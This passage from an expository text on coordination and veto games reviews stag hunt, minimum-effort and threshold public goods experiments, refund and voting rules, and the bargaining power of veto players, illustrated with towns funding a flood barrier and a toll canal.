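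|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 35% | 37% | 83% |
| 2 | 46% | 49% | 56% | 72% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 63% | 51% |
| 4 | 100% | 74% | 81% | 36% |

Contributions rose with the threshold, and in the stag hunt they stayed far above the zero that risk dominance and global games select. But they rose too slowly to keep up with the requirement. When all four players had to contribute, a contribution rate of more than three-quarters would have produced the good only about a third of the time. In the barrier example's units, the average payoff would be about 34 at a threshold of one and between 2 and 3 at a threshold of four, far from Bolle's equality. The true success rate under unanimity was probably higher, because players contributed significantly more when that game came late in the session.

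Contributing to the four-player stag hunt was only just worthwhile. A player with higher stakes needed a 40 per cent chance that all three others would contribute, and the actual chance was about 44 per cent. With lower costs, ranging from 22.5 to 30 per cent of the benefit, between 93 and 99.7 per cent of players contributed when success required unanimity.

Bolle and Spiller (2021), in *Cooperation against all predictions*, report cooperation rates of 70.3 to 99.7 per cent in four kinds of four-player stag hunt, although three prominent theories of equilibrium selection all favour no cooperation. Both ends of that range match contribution rates in the sixteen games, so the 2021 paper is probably a further analysis of the same data.

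The players did not behave as if they all contributed at random with the same probability. In about a quarter of cases, a player contributed in all eight rounds at a given threshold, and in about a seventh, in none. Bolle fits the data with a mixture of types, in which 10 to 20 per cent of players always contribute and 5 per cent never do. Most of the others look for the best equilibrium that treats everyone alike, and a smaller group looks for the most efficient one, whether or not it is fair.

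In the experiment, a player who had been pivotal in one round was more likely to contribute in the next, particularly in the stag hunt, even though the next group consisted of different people. Players with lower costs also contributed more, whereas in the fully mixed equilibrium high-cost players must contribute more often to keep everyone indifferent between contributing and not. People seem to have thought it natural for those who could contribute at low cost to do so.

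### The minimum-effort game

Results were much bleaker in an older set of experiments, in which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students each choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own effort (Crawford 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned 10 cents.

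Any of the seven effort levels is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Players' choices were widely spread at first, but by the tenth round 72 per cent were choosing 1, the lowest level. When the experimenters made effort free, 96 per cent were choosing 7 within five rounds. When they restored the cost, 84 per cent had gone down to 1 within another five. The students evidently understood the game and could coordinate on the highest level when doing so was safe, but a few rounds of success did not teach them to trust one another once it was risky again.

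Pairs did far better under the same payoffs. In fixed pairs, 90 per cent of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend.

Crawford explains the contrast by the effect of a small departure. When a large group plays together, one person lowering their effort makes lower effort the best reply for everyone. When people meet in random pairs, most never meet that person, so high effort can survive a few defections.

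### Why the two sets of results differ

The required confidence calculated for the towns explains much of the difference. Suppose a player in the minimum-effort game is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to choose 7 or 1. With the original payoffs, 7 is the better choice only if there is more than an even chance that all the others will choose it. The player therefore needs more than 0.50 confidence in the partner in a pair, and more than about 0.95 confidence in each of the others in a group of 15.

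*Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, 2023) found that group size isn't the only thing that matters. In its experiment with 78 groups of four in Copenhagen, effort cost two-thirds of its benefit, so the confidence a player needed was 0.87. Average effort started at about 5, but the average group minimum was already below 3, and effort then declined. Only 7 of the 78 groups reached the best equilibrium. The table compares these results with those of the four-player stag hunts, in order of the confidence a player needed.

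| Experiment | Group size | Cost as a share of benefit | Confidence needed in each other player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, fixed pairs | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 90% of players at the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Spiller and Bolle, lower costs | 4 | 0.225–0.30 | 0.61–0.67 | 93–99.7% contributed |
| Spiller and Bolle, equal cost ratios | 4 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 74–81% contributed |
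| Gärtner and colleagues | 4 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 7 of 78 groups reached the best equilibrium |
| Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, large groups | 14–16 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 72% of players at the lowest effort by round ten |

The theory predicts this order, but the comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in other ways. Pairs who changed partners needed the same 0.50 as fixed pairs and didn't climb, so getting to know a partner also matters. Spiller and Bolle cite contrary evidence on group size from an experiment by Nick Feltovich and Philip Grossman on stag hunts with two to seven players. Without communication, between 37 and 45 per cent contributed, whatever the group size.

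The number of choices probably contributes too. In a stag hunt, a fairly confident player must either contribute or not. In the minimum-effort game, the same player can choose 5 while a slightly less confident one chooses 3. The 3 then sets the group's result, and the sensible reply for everyone else is to drop to 3. Four cautious but well-meaning people can therefore produce a poor first round, which they then treat as evidence about one another.

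Feedback seems a less likely explanation. Players in the four-player games learned how many had contributed, whereas most players in the minimum-effort game learned only the minimum. But Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also ran versions in which they announced everyone's choice, and this seemed to make little difference.

### What restores cooperation

Devetag and Ortmann (2006) surveyed the experiments that followed in *When and Why?*. Several laboratories had reproduced the collapse, but others had found ways to prevent it. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because large groups in minimum-effort games failed reliably under the original conditions, and the survey mostly shows that many changes to those conditions can help them coordinate.

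Raising the reward for the best outcome and lowering the cost of effort both helped. An experiment on collective action by Anauati and co-authors suggests that a larger reward makes cooperation worth a bigger risk and leads people to expect more cooperation from others. Smaller steps between effort levels also helped in some cases. When players could choose among 101 levels instead of seven, groups tended to raise their effort gradually, perhaps because a player who makes a small increase loses little if nobody follows.

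Experiments conflict on whether playing more rounds helps groups reach the best equilibrium. Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart found that only one of six groups reached it in 10 rounds, while five of six did in 90. Gärtner and colleagues tested whether the longer horizon or the smaller stakes per round had caused this difference, and found no effect of either. Three of 38 groups reached the best equilibrium in 10 rounds, and four of 40 did in 50 rounds. Their result is more reliable because their sample was much larger, although they used groups of four and the earlier study used groups of eight.

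Communication had the clearest effect. In two-player stag hunts run by Russell Cooper and colleagues, coordination failure was widespread when players couldn't talk and still significant when only one could send a message. Two-way communication eliminated it. Existing relationships can also help. Starmer and colleagues had groups whose members knew one another to varying degrees play minimum-effort games. Close-knit groups were very likely to reach the better equilibria, mainly, it seems, because of what members expected of one another, more than how much they cared about one another's payoffs.

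## Whether a refusal costs those who had agreed

In the stag hunt experiments, a single refusal cost every contributor money, so players had good reason to hesitate. Many vetoes do no such damage because they only preserve the status quo, meaning whatever stays in force if the players fail to agree. When one parliament rejects a treaty that every state must ratify, the states that have already ratified it carry on as before. When one resident of an apartment building votes against a new lift, the neighbours who voted for it keep their money.

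Both kinds of refusal stop the project, but players have different reasons for them, and different things will change their minds.

### Consent that costs nothing until everyone agrees

Suppose the two towns sign a treaty under which neither pays its 20 until both have ratified.

| | Town B ratifies | Town B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A ratifies** | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| **Town A refuses** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

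Under the treaty's refund rule, nobody has to pay unless enough players agree. This turns each −20 in the original barrier game into a 0 and changes nothing else.

With n players, the ratification game works like this. Each player i consents or refuses. If all n consent, player i receives a benefit v and pays a cost c, which may differ from the other players' benefits and costs. If anyone refuses, every player gets 0. Take a player whose benefit exceeds its cost, and consider what the others might do:

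- If at least one of them refuses, the project fails whatever player i does. Consenting and refusing both give 0.
- If all of them consent, consenting gives v − c, which is positive, and refusing gives 0.

Consenting is therefore never worse than refusing and is sometimes better, so it is weakly dominant. By the same argument, refusing is weakly dominant for a player whose cost exceeds its benefit.

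The proof doesn't establish how likely the others are to consent. In the stag hunt, a town needed 0.4 confidence that its neighbour would cooperate. Here, if the others consent with probability p, a town expects 30p from ratifying and 0 from refusing, so ratifying is better for any p above zero, however many towns there are.

Joint refusal is still a Nash equilibrium, though. Four towns can answer in 16 ways, and 12 of these are equilibria. In one, all four consent. In the other 11, at least two refuse, so no town can change the result alone. All 11 rely on towns playing a weakly dominated strategy, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, make the same point about fund-raising with a money-back guarantee, where giving nothing remains an equilibrium but a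 player who contributes alone no longer loses anything. They cite a proof by Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman that if players avoid dominated strategies and allow for small mistakes by others, only the equilibria that fund the project remain.

### Refunds that cover only part of the loss

Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, describes refunds by a rate r, the share of a contribution returned if the project fails. At r = 0 the two towns are in a stag hunt, and at r = 1 they are in the ratification game. Between these values, a town that takes part loses 20(1 − r) if its neighbour refuses, so it needs a confidence of at least 20(1 − r) / (30 + 20(1 − r)) that its neighbour will take part. The table also gives the confidence needed when ten towns decide independently and all must take part.

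| Share refunded | Confidence needed, two towns | Confidence needed in each other town, ten towns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| All | Any above 0 | Any above 0 |

In a large group, a refund has to be almost complete before it helps much. Two experiments that Feige reviews are consistent with this. In one, by Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker, groups with a half refund didn't seem to succeed more often than groups with none, though only two groups had a half refund. In the other, by Julian Rauchdobler and colleagues, groups facing the highest threshold succeeded 17 per cent of the time with no refund, 27 per cent with a partial one and 55 per cent with a full one.

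### When the project can do without some players

Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, call a threshold game with a refund a subscription game and one without a refund a contribution game, terms they take from the economists Anat Admati and Motty Perry. Both games model situations such as public radio fund drives and campaigns for new university buildings. Lee (2012), in *Gaining Assurances*, finds guarantees similar to the refund in federal deposit insurance and in daily-deal websites such as Groupon. Lee argues that a guarantee makes it less risky to rely on other people, whereas the traditional approach tries to change what people expect of one another.

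When the project needs everyone to agree, a refund removes the only reason a player who gains from the project had to refuse. When it needs fewer, players are still tempted to free-ride. Suppose three of the four towns must agree. The table shows what a town gains by agreeing instead of refusing under four rules.

| Rule | At most one other town agrees | Two others agree | All three others agree |
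|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, only those who agreed pay | −20 | 30 | −20 |
| Refund, only those who agreed pay | 0 | 30 | −20 |
| No refund, all four pay if three agree | −20 | 30 | 0 |
| Refund, all four pay if three agree | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The refund removes the −20 on the left, which is the loss from a wasted contribution. It leaves the −20 on the right, which a town saves by letting the other three build the barrier. Making everyone pay once enough have volunteered removes the −20 on the right but leaves the one on the left. Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Efficiency in a forced contribution threshold public good game*, show that this rule always leaves three symmetric equilibria, in which everyone volunteers, nobody does, or each player volunteers with some probability in between.

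With both rules together, agreeing is weakly dominant at any threshold. This amounts to a binding majority vote, and the drawback is that a town may have to pay for a barrier it voted against. If all four towns must agree, no town can free-ride on the others, so the refund alone is enough to make agreeing weakly dominant.

A refund still helps when only three of the four towns are needed. In the best symmetric equilibrium, each town takes part with probability 0.82 instead of 0.78, and the barrier goes up 85 per cent of the time instead of 79. Without a refund, participation collapses if the probability falls below 0.54. The refund removes this tipping point, because a town that risks nothing should join if there is any chance that exactly two others will, provided a third is unlikely. When any three of five towns are enough, the only symmetric equilibrium without a refund is no barrier.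 With a refund, each town takes part with probability 0.62 and the barrier goes up 71 per cent of the time. The remaining failures come from free-riding.

### Placing a refusal

These games can be classified by whether the others can succeed without a given player and whether that player loses its contribution if the project fails. The brackets show why a player who would gain from the project might still refuse.

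| | The contribution is lost if the project fails | Nothing is lost if the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The others cannot succeed without this player** | Stag hunt (fear) | Veto over a vote or ratification (neither fear nor free-riding) |
| **The others can succeed without this player** | Contribution game needing more than one player but not all (fear and free-riding) | Subscription game needing fewer than all; volunteer's dilemma (free-riding) |

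The volunteer's dilemma has no refund rule, but it belongs in the bottom right because one contributor is enough, so no volunteer contributes to a project that fails.

Whether a refusal costs those who had agreed depends on when they spend their money, whatever the legal form of the veto. If town A starts digging before B has ratified, B's refusal costs A what it spent on the digging, and A is back in a stag hunt. Alberti and Cartwright (2016), in *Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods*, make a similar distinction between apartment buildings and climate policy. A resident can't start altering the building without the others' consent, whereas Europe can cut its emissions even if the United States does not, so an American refusal can partly waste what Europe has spent.

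### Why a player would still refuse

If everyone must agree and nobody pays until they do, the fear that drives refusal in a stag hunt has gone. The remaining reasons are different:

- **Opposition.** The barrier may cost town B more than it is worth to B, which then wants a cheaper barrier or a payment.
- **Hold-out.** B gains from the treaty but withholds consent to get a larger share. The dominance argument assumed one final vote on fixed terms, so it doesn't rule this out when a refusal might bring a better offer.
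- **Adverse information.** B's engineer may have found sand under the site. If the barrier would be worthless on sand, B should refuse once it thinks sand is more than 60 per cent likely, because 50 × 0.4 is only 20.
- **A cost of consenting.** B's mayor may lose support by backing a barrier that never goes up.

Assurances that the other towns will ratify do nothing about opposition, hold-out or sand. They may even encourage a town that is holding out, because it learns that its signature is the last one missing.

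If those who consent lose something when agreement fails, a small stag hunt can return. Suppose a town loses 5 whenever it ratifies and the treaty fails. With a single neighbour, it needs a confidence of 5/35, or about 0.14, that the neighbour will ratify. With ten towns, it needs about 0.81 for each of the others. Cartwright and Stepanova give the example of staff trying to remove an incompetent manager, who will go if enough of them complain. If too few do, those who complained face recriminations. Reassurance can help when the loss comes from a failed agreement. If the mayor lost support only once the barrier went up, the loss would simply reduce the benefit of the barrier, and reassurance would again be useless.

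In theory, a town may also refuse out of habit if it is certain that someone else will refuse, since it then has no reason to consent. But with a full refund, consenting costs it nothing, so even a slight doubt about whether someone else will refuse should lead it to consent. A refusal that persists under a full refund is therefore a reason to examine the terms of the deal and what the town knows.

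### Refunds in the laboratory

Dawes and colleagues compared a money-back guarantee with a "fair share" rule, which made everyone contribute if the group effort succeeded. Each player made a single all-or-nothing choice. In three replications, the guarantee did no better than the standard game with neither rule, while fair share raised contributions significantly. They had predicted this because they reasoned that a player who expects the guarantee to persuade others to contribute has a reason not to contribute. The players' stated expectations only partly supported this explanation.

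Later experiments found more support for refunds. Feige reports that Amnon Rapoport and Dalit Eshed-Levy found higher success rates with a refund, which suggests that fear matters too, although they still got their best results by forcing contributions. List and Lucking-Riley (2002) report that Bagnoli and Michael McKee confirmed in the laboratory that a refund can produce efficient provision.

Cadsby and Maynes had groups of ten play for up to 25 rounds. In the version closest to a fund drive, each player had 10 tokens a round and could give any amount. When the project needed 75 tokens, the three groups without a refund averaged totals of 2, 31 and 4 tokens a round over the last five rounds, while the four groups with a refund averaged between 66 and 76. The refund stopped contributions from collapsing, but groups with it often fell just short, reaching the threshold in only 24 of 100 rounds,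 against 6 of 75 without it.

Refunds seem to matter most when the target is hard to reach. Feige reports that in the experiment by Rauchdobler and colleagues, raising the threshold cut the success rate by 58 percentage points without a refund, by 46 with a partial refund, and by less still with a full one. Jennifer Coats and colleagues found that a refund helped when players chose simultaneously but made no difference when they chose in turn. The fear explanation predicts this, since the last players to choose can see whether their money will be wasted.

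The guarantee may have failed in 1986 partly because each group played only once. In repeated games without a refund, players who lose money in one round have more reason to hold back in the next.

### Voting on contributions

A binding unanimous vote protects contributors more than a refund does, because members agree on exactly what each will pay and nobody can then pay less. Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014), in *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, tested such a vote with 240 students in groups of five. Each group had to contribute enough to reach a threshold, which the computer drew at random between 16 and 24 units, or each member lost 10 of an initial 25 currency units. Groups that fell short got no refund of their contributions.

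Some groups chose contributions in each of ten rounds, without a vote. Others had up to ten rounds to agree unanimously on a list of contributions, and if they failed, nobody contributed. In a third version, members voted first on the total and then on how to divide it. In half the groups, each unit cost every member the same, while in the other half it cost three members 1.25 each and two members 0.77 each. The table shows how many of the eight groups in each condition reached the threshold, using the tenth round for groups without a vote.

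| | Equal costs | Unequal costs |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Vote on the list of contributions | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Vote on the total, then on the shares | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

With equal costs, groups often failed without a vote and almost always succeeded with one. With unequal costs, only one more group succeeded with a vote than without, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was small partly because groups with unequal costs did surprisingly well without a vote. Feige and colleagues suggest that members with different costs had several defensible ideas of a fair share, so one member could give a little less without the others retaliating.

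Unequal costs also slowed agreement. Six of the eight equal-cost groups voting on a full list agreed within two rounds, but only one of the eight unequal-cost groups did. All 16 voting groups with unequal costs settled on equal or nearly equal payoffs, although giving more of the work to the two low-cost members would have raised the group's expected total from 101 to 104.6. In a follow-up, *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2017) found that groups often agreed on the best total even when the vote was not binding.

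The 2014 vote let members make proposals about one another, protected them from wasting money and stopped them from free-riding, all at the same time. Alberti and Cartwright separated some of these effects by giving every group a full refund. In one version, players chose only their own contributions. In another, they also suggested what everyone else should give, and in a third, the project went ahead only if all the suggestions matched. Making suggestions had no effect on success, but requiring them to match raised it once players had some experience.

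Their explanation is that requiring agreement makes an equal split the obvious choice, because anyone who departs from it makes the whole group worse off. Without that requirement, no division of the cost has this property. Unequal endowments did not lower the success rate when agreement was required. Poorer members apparently accepted an equal split that took a larger share of what they had.

In an experiment that Jeffrey Banks, Charles Plott and David Porter published in 1988, groups that needed unanimous approval achieved 8 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 32 per cent in an earlier experiment without a vote. The project had no threshold, so every contribution bought more of the public good. After members proposed their contributions, the group voted, and a single no vote returned all the money. When nobody used the veto, groups achieved 57.5 per cent of the possible gains,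 but this happened in only 13 per cent of rounds. Since a veto returned everyone's money, fear of losing a contribution can't explain the vetoes. Players may have been objecting to how little others had offered, or holding out for a better proposal in the next round.

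## Whether it pays to be indispensable

A player who vetoes a proposal in the hope of a better one is relying on the others to offer more for its consent. This usually works when a group is dividing a sum of money, and in theory a lone veto holder can take almost everything. But when each player has to contribute to a shared project, a veto holder tends to end up worse off than the players without a veto.

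### Dividing a fixed sum

Suppose three towns have a grant of 120 to divide. A division takes effect if town A and at least one of the other two, B and C, accept it, so A is the only veto player. An equal split gives each town 40, but A and B would both prefer 70 for A and 50 for B. C would then get nothing, so it has reason to offer A 90 and keep 30. B can outbid C by offering A 110 and keeping 10. The bidding stops only when A has all 120, because A can always switch partners and no division can pass without A.

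The core is the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by acting together. In a simple game where any winning coalition can share out the whole sum, a division belongs to the core only if every winning coalition receives the whole sum. If one received less, its members could take the outsiders' share and split it among themselves.

*Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) states that the core of such a game is non-empty if and only if the game has a veto player. If a player has no veto, some winning coalition doesn't include that player. In a core division this coalition gets the whole sum, so the player gets 0. If nobody has a veto, everybody would have to get 0, but the shares must add up to the whole sum, so the core is empty. If there are veto players, any division that gives them the whole sum is in the core, because every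 winning coalition contains all of them and so already gets the whole sum.

Without A's veto, any two of the three towns could impose a division, and the bidding would never stop. If A and B agree on 60 each, C can offer A 70 and keep 50. B, now with nothing, can offer C 60 and keep 60, and so on.

The core gives A much more than the Shapley–Shubik index, which would give it two-thirds of the grant. If there are several veto players, any split of the sum between them is in the core. The nucleolus, a rule that picks a single division by making the worst-treated coalition as well off as possible, gives them equal shares.

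### Offers, rejections and deadlines

The core does not model the bargaining process. Winter (1996), in *Voting and Vetoing*, modelled committee members who exchange offers, and found that members without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium. He then studied two ways to protect them, setting a deadline and adding more members without a veto.

Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007), in *The Paradox of New Members*, solve a version of Winter's game in which three players have up to 20 rounds to divide 120 points. In each round a random draw picks one player to propose a division, and all three vote. The game ends if the veto player and at least one other accept. Otherwise it goes on to the next round, and if the proposal in round 20 fails, everyone gets nothing.

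Whoever proposes in round 20 can keep all 120, since the others lose nothing by accepting 0. Each player has a one-in-three chance of being that proposer, so reaching round 20 is worth 40 to each, and in round 19 anyone will accept 40. The round 19 proposer therefore gives 40 to one other player, keeps 80, and leaves the third with nothing. A, the veto player, can choose either B or C, but B and C must each choose A. A averages 53.3 as a result, while B and C average 33.3 because each is sometimes left out. In round 18, A will therefore accept no less than 53.3, and the gap between A and the others grows with each earlier round.

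| Rounds left | Veto player's expected payoff | Expected payoff of each other player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 64.7 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 104.7 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 118 | 1 |

A close deadline therefore does protect the others. With one round left, the veto is worth nothing at all.

Costly delay works in a similar way. Suppose there is no deadline but the sum shrinks after each rejection, so that only a share d of it survives. Let a be the veto player's expected share and b that of each other player, so that a + 2b = 1. A third of the time the veto player proposes and keeps 1 − db, and the rest of the time it accepts da. So a = (1 − db)/3 + 2da/3, which gives a = (2 − d)/(6 − 5d). If rejection destroys half the sum, the veto player expects 43 per cent. If it destroys a twentieth, the veto player can better afford to wait and expects 84 per cent, and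 this share approaches 100 per cent as the loss from delay approaches zero.

### What veto players earn in the laboratory

Drouvelis and colleagues had 48 students play the 20-round game ten times, with new groups and roles each time. The veto player's equilibrium payoff is 118, but veto players averaged only about 70 over the whole session. Their average rose to 79 in the last four games as they learned. In a comparison game where any two players could pass a division, the player in the same seat averaged 41, so the veto roughly doubled its holder's earnings.

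In the first game, the students often split the points equally, either among all three players or within a pair. Veto players soon noticed that they needed only one partner, and that a partner would vote for a proposal that left the third player with nothing. In the last four games, no veto player accepted an offer of 40, while the other players accepted 42 per cent of such offers.

In another version, a fourth player joined with a single vote while the number of votes needed stayed the same. The other three could now pass a proposal without the strong player. They hardly ever did, but the possibility alone was enough to lower the strong player's average from 70 to 53.

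*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) found that committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without one. Players without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto players, and a veto was most valuable to someone who could also propose. According to Sung's *Dissertation abstract* (2007), the experiment compared urgent committees, where the money shrank by 50 per cent after a rejection, with non-urgent ones, where it shrank by 5 per cent.

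The table shows the share that veto players took when they and one partner divided everything, leaving the third player with nothing. The figures for Kagel, Sung and Winter come from the 5 per cent version.

| Experiment | Veto player's role | Equilibrium share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drouvelis and colleagues | Proposing | 98% | 67% |
| Drouvelis and colleagues | Accepting | 98% | 61% |
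| Kagel, Sung and Winter | Proposing | 92% | 62% |
| Kagel, Sung and Winter | Accepting | 80% | 52% |

In both experiments, the veto player got a much larger share than its partner when it proposed, but about 30 percentage points less than the theory predicts. Sung concludes that barring veto players from proposing, for instance by not letting them chair committees, would greatly reduce their power. That seems right for a committee that meets once, but it is less clear for one that meets repeatedly.

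### When each agreement becomes the next status quo

A budget or a tariff usually stays in force until someone changes it. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) models three players who divide a sum in every period. If a proposal fails, last period's division stays in place. The veto player and one other must agree to any change, and each player is equally likely to propose.

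Suppose the three towns start with 40 each and care only about the current period. When A first proposes, it offers B the same 40, takes C's 40 and ends up with 80. The next time A proposes, it asks for all 120. C now has nothing, so it loses nothing by agreeing. From then on A refuses every change.

If players are patient, B demands extra money now in return for its vote, because it can see that once A holds a large share, B's own bargaining position will be permanently weaker. A's share still rises, but more slowly, and in Nunnari's equilibrium it gets arbitrarily close to the whole without ever reaching it. Sometimes A even backs a change that cuts its own share if the change leaves another player with very little, since that player's vote will be cheaper next time.

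Nunnari also finds that as long as the veto player sometimes gets to propose, giving it fewer chances only delays the outcome. If it can never propose, the others never offer it more than it already has, and together they keep what they started with.

In one set of laboratory experiments, most agreements gave money only to the veto player and one partner. The veto player's share rose gradually, and rose faster in groups that had less reason to care about the future. The only divisions that lasted gave the veto player most of the money.

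Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, dispute that the veto player always gets everything in the end. They add a requirement that groups of players cannot jointly do better by switching strategies, and find that B and C can then protect each other if both are patient and start with large shares. B refuses to help A take C's share, because A would take B's next. The veto player may even gain by letting B and C propose more often, since this can break up their cooperation. Sethi and Verriest report that their results fit the existing experimental data better than earlier models do. They and Nunnari disagree about how far the division drifts toward the veto player, and the starting division matters much more in their account than in Nunnari's.

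Patience can also matter when players have a new sum to divide each time. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) shows how the same three towns could keep splitting a grant equally. The towns agree that if anyone departs from the equal split, A will take everything from then on. If A offers B the entire grant this year, B would get nothing afterwards, instead of a third every year. B turns the offer down if it puts a weight of at least two-thirds on the future.

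The arrangement fails if A can make secret side payments to the others. B refused because it would otherwise lose money later, and A can now cover that loss. The others could punish whoever took a public payment, but they can't respond to one they don't see. Ali and Liu prove that if the veto player can secretly trade payments with each of the others, it takes the whole sum in every period, however patient everyone is.

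### When the indispensable player has to pay

In the cases so far, someone else provided the money. The towns must pay for the flood barrier themselves, and a town that refuses also hurts itself.

Suppose four towns need three participants, and town 1 has to be one of them. If the towns could agree on roles, town 1 would always participate and gain 30, while one of the other three would stay out and gain 50.

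Without agreed roles, town 1 takes part for certain in the best equilibrium that treats the other three towns alike. Each of those three then makes the difference with its own 20 only if exactly one of the other two joins. If each joins with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting that equal to 0.4 gives p = 0.72 as the higher solution.

| Rule | Chance of a barrier | Town 1's average payoff | Each other town's average payoff |
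|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of four | 79% | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Three, including town 1 | 81% | 20.7 | 26.2 |

Town 1's veto makes everyone else slightly better off and town 1 worse off. The others can count on town 1 and can still free-ride on one another.

Town 1 cannot do better in equilibrium by being less reliable. If it refuses, there is no barrier and it gets 0, so if it randomised, it would also expect 0 from taking part. An ordinary town that refuses still has some chance of benefiting from a barrier the others built.

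Experimenters tested this game with 208 people in groups of four. The benefit was 50, as for the towns, but in eurocents. Each person started a round with 30 cents and decided whether to contribute, without talking to or paying the others. For half the participants, contributing cost each player 20 cents, as for the towns. For the other half, a player with special power paid three times as much to contribute as each of the others. Participants played each game for eight rounds, in the same role but with a different mix of people each round.

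About 80 per cent of veto players contributed, significantly more often than ordinary players. Those whose cost was three times that of the ordinary players contributed almost as often. Veto players earned significantly less than the ordinary players in their groups, and they could have evened up the payoffs by contributing less often, but didn't. Groups with one powerful player produced the good somewhat more often than groups of equals, though the evidence for this was weaker.

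The experiment included a second kind of powerful player, whose contribution broke ties. A group needed two contributors if one was the tie-breaker, and three otherwise. In theory the tie-breaker can profit by staying out, because the other three must then all contribute, which gives each of them 30 and the tie-breaker 50. In practice, tie-breakers with ordinary costs contributed almost as often as veto players and, like them, earned less than the other players. When contributing cost tie-breakers three times as much as it cost the others, they contributed less often than the ordinary players.

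The simplest rule, that a player with special power always contributes, best matched what people did. Its predictions were still far off in places, and contributions fell over the eight rounds of each game. But the result fits the finding from the ordinary threshold games that people who had been pivotal in one round were more likely to contribute in the next. Knowing that the outcome depends on them seems to make people contribute.

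### What decides which result applies

The two sets of results differ partly because the bargaining games let players trade money for votes and the barrier game doesn't. Town 1's veto becomes valuable once it can sell its consent. Participation by three towns costs 60 in all and the barrier gives each of the four towns 50, so the net gain is 140. Suppose town 1 can commit itself to a contract that is void unless all four towns sign. Each of the other three pays 49 into a fund, which covers the 60 and leaves 87 for town 1. The others are still 1 better off than with no barrier, and town 1 gains 137 instead of 20.7. Real towns would probably reject such lopsided terms, as players without a veto often rejected small offers in the laboratory, but town 1 could ask for much less and still gain far more than 20.7.

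Being able to pay isn't quite enough, though. B and C bid against each other for A's vote because whichever of them A left out would get nothing. A town that stays out of the barrier gets 50 for free, so towns don't compete to join. Without that competition, town 1 has to make its threat to walk away believable, even though carrying out that threat would leave town 1 unprotected too. A veto is therefore most valuable when its holder can charge for consent, can wait without losing much, and deals with people who lose by being left out.

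A good fallback helps for the same reason, since it reduces what a player loses by waiting, but only if the others need that player's agreement. Suppose three towns vote once on how to divide 120, with a random proposer, and each gets 20 if the vote fails. Each town expects 40 under either unanimity or majority rule. Now suppose one town's fallback rises to 30.

| Rule | Town with a fallback of 30 | Each town with a fallback of 20 |
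|---|---|---|
| All three must accept | 46.7 | 36.7 |
| Any two must accept | 33.3 | 43.3 |

Under unanimity, the others have to pay the town at least 30 for its vote. Under majority rule, they buy the cheaper vote instead, and the town with the better fallback gets something only when it makes the proposal.

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, prove a general version of this. Under unanimity, a player's payoff always rises with its fallback. Under any lower threshold, as the fallback improves, the payoff either falls throughout or rises at first and then falls. In their experiment with groups of three, a good fallback was an advantage under unanimity, as predicted. Under majority rule, the player with the best fallback was left out more often, also as predicted, but didn't consistently earn less.

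### Many owners who each have a veto

A single veto player who can charge for its consent does well. Several of them at once can ruin one another.

Suppose a canal passes through n towns, and each town sets a toll for its own stretch. A barge needs to pass through all of them, so every town can veto any voyage. Barge owners value the trip at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if the tolls add up to P, a share 1 − P of the barges travels. Letting a barge through costs a town nothing.

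If a town charges p and the other towns' tolls add up to R, the town earns p(1 − p − R). This is largest when 1 − 2p − R = 0, or p = 1 − (p + R). Since p + R is the total toll, which is the same for every town, all n towns charge the same amount. Then p = 1 − np, so p = 1/(n + 1). The total toll is n/(n + 1), and the share of barges that travel is 1/(n + 1).

| Towns on the canal | Toll in each town | Total toll | Barges that travel | All towns' income | Each town's income |
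|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 9% | 0.083 | 0.008 |

Each town charges less as the number of towns grows, but the combined toll is still far too high. A town that raises its toll ignores the revenue the other towns lose from the barges it drives away. If ten towns set one joint toll of 0.5 and split the proceeds, each would earn three times as much, and more than five times as many barges would get through.

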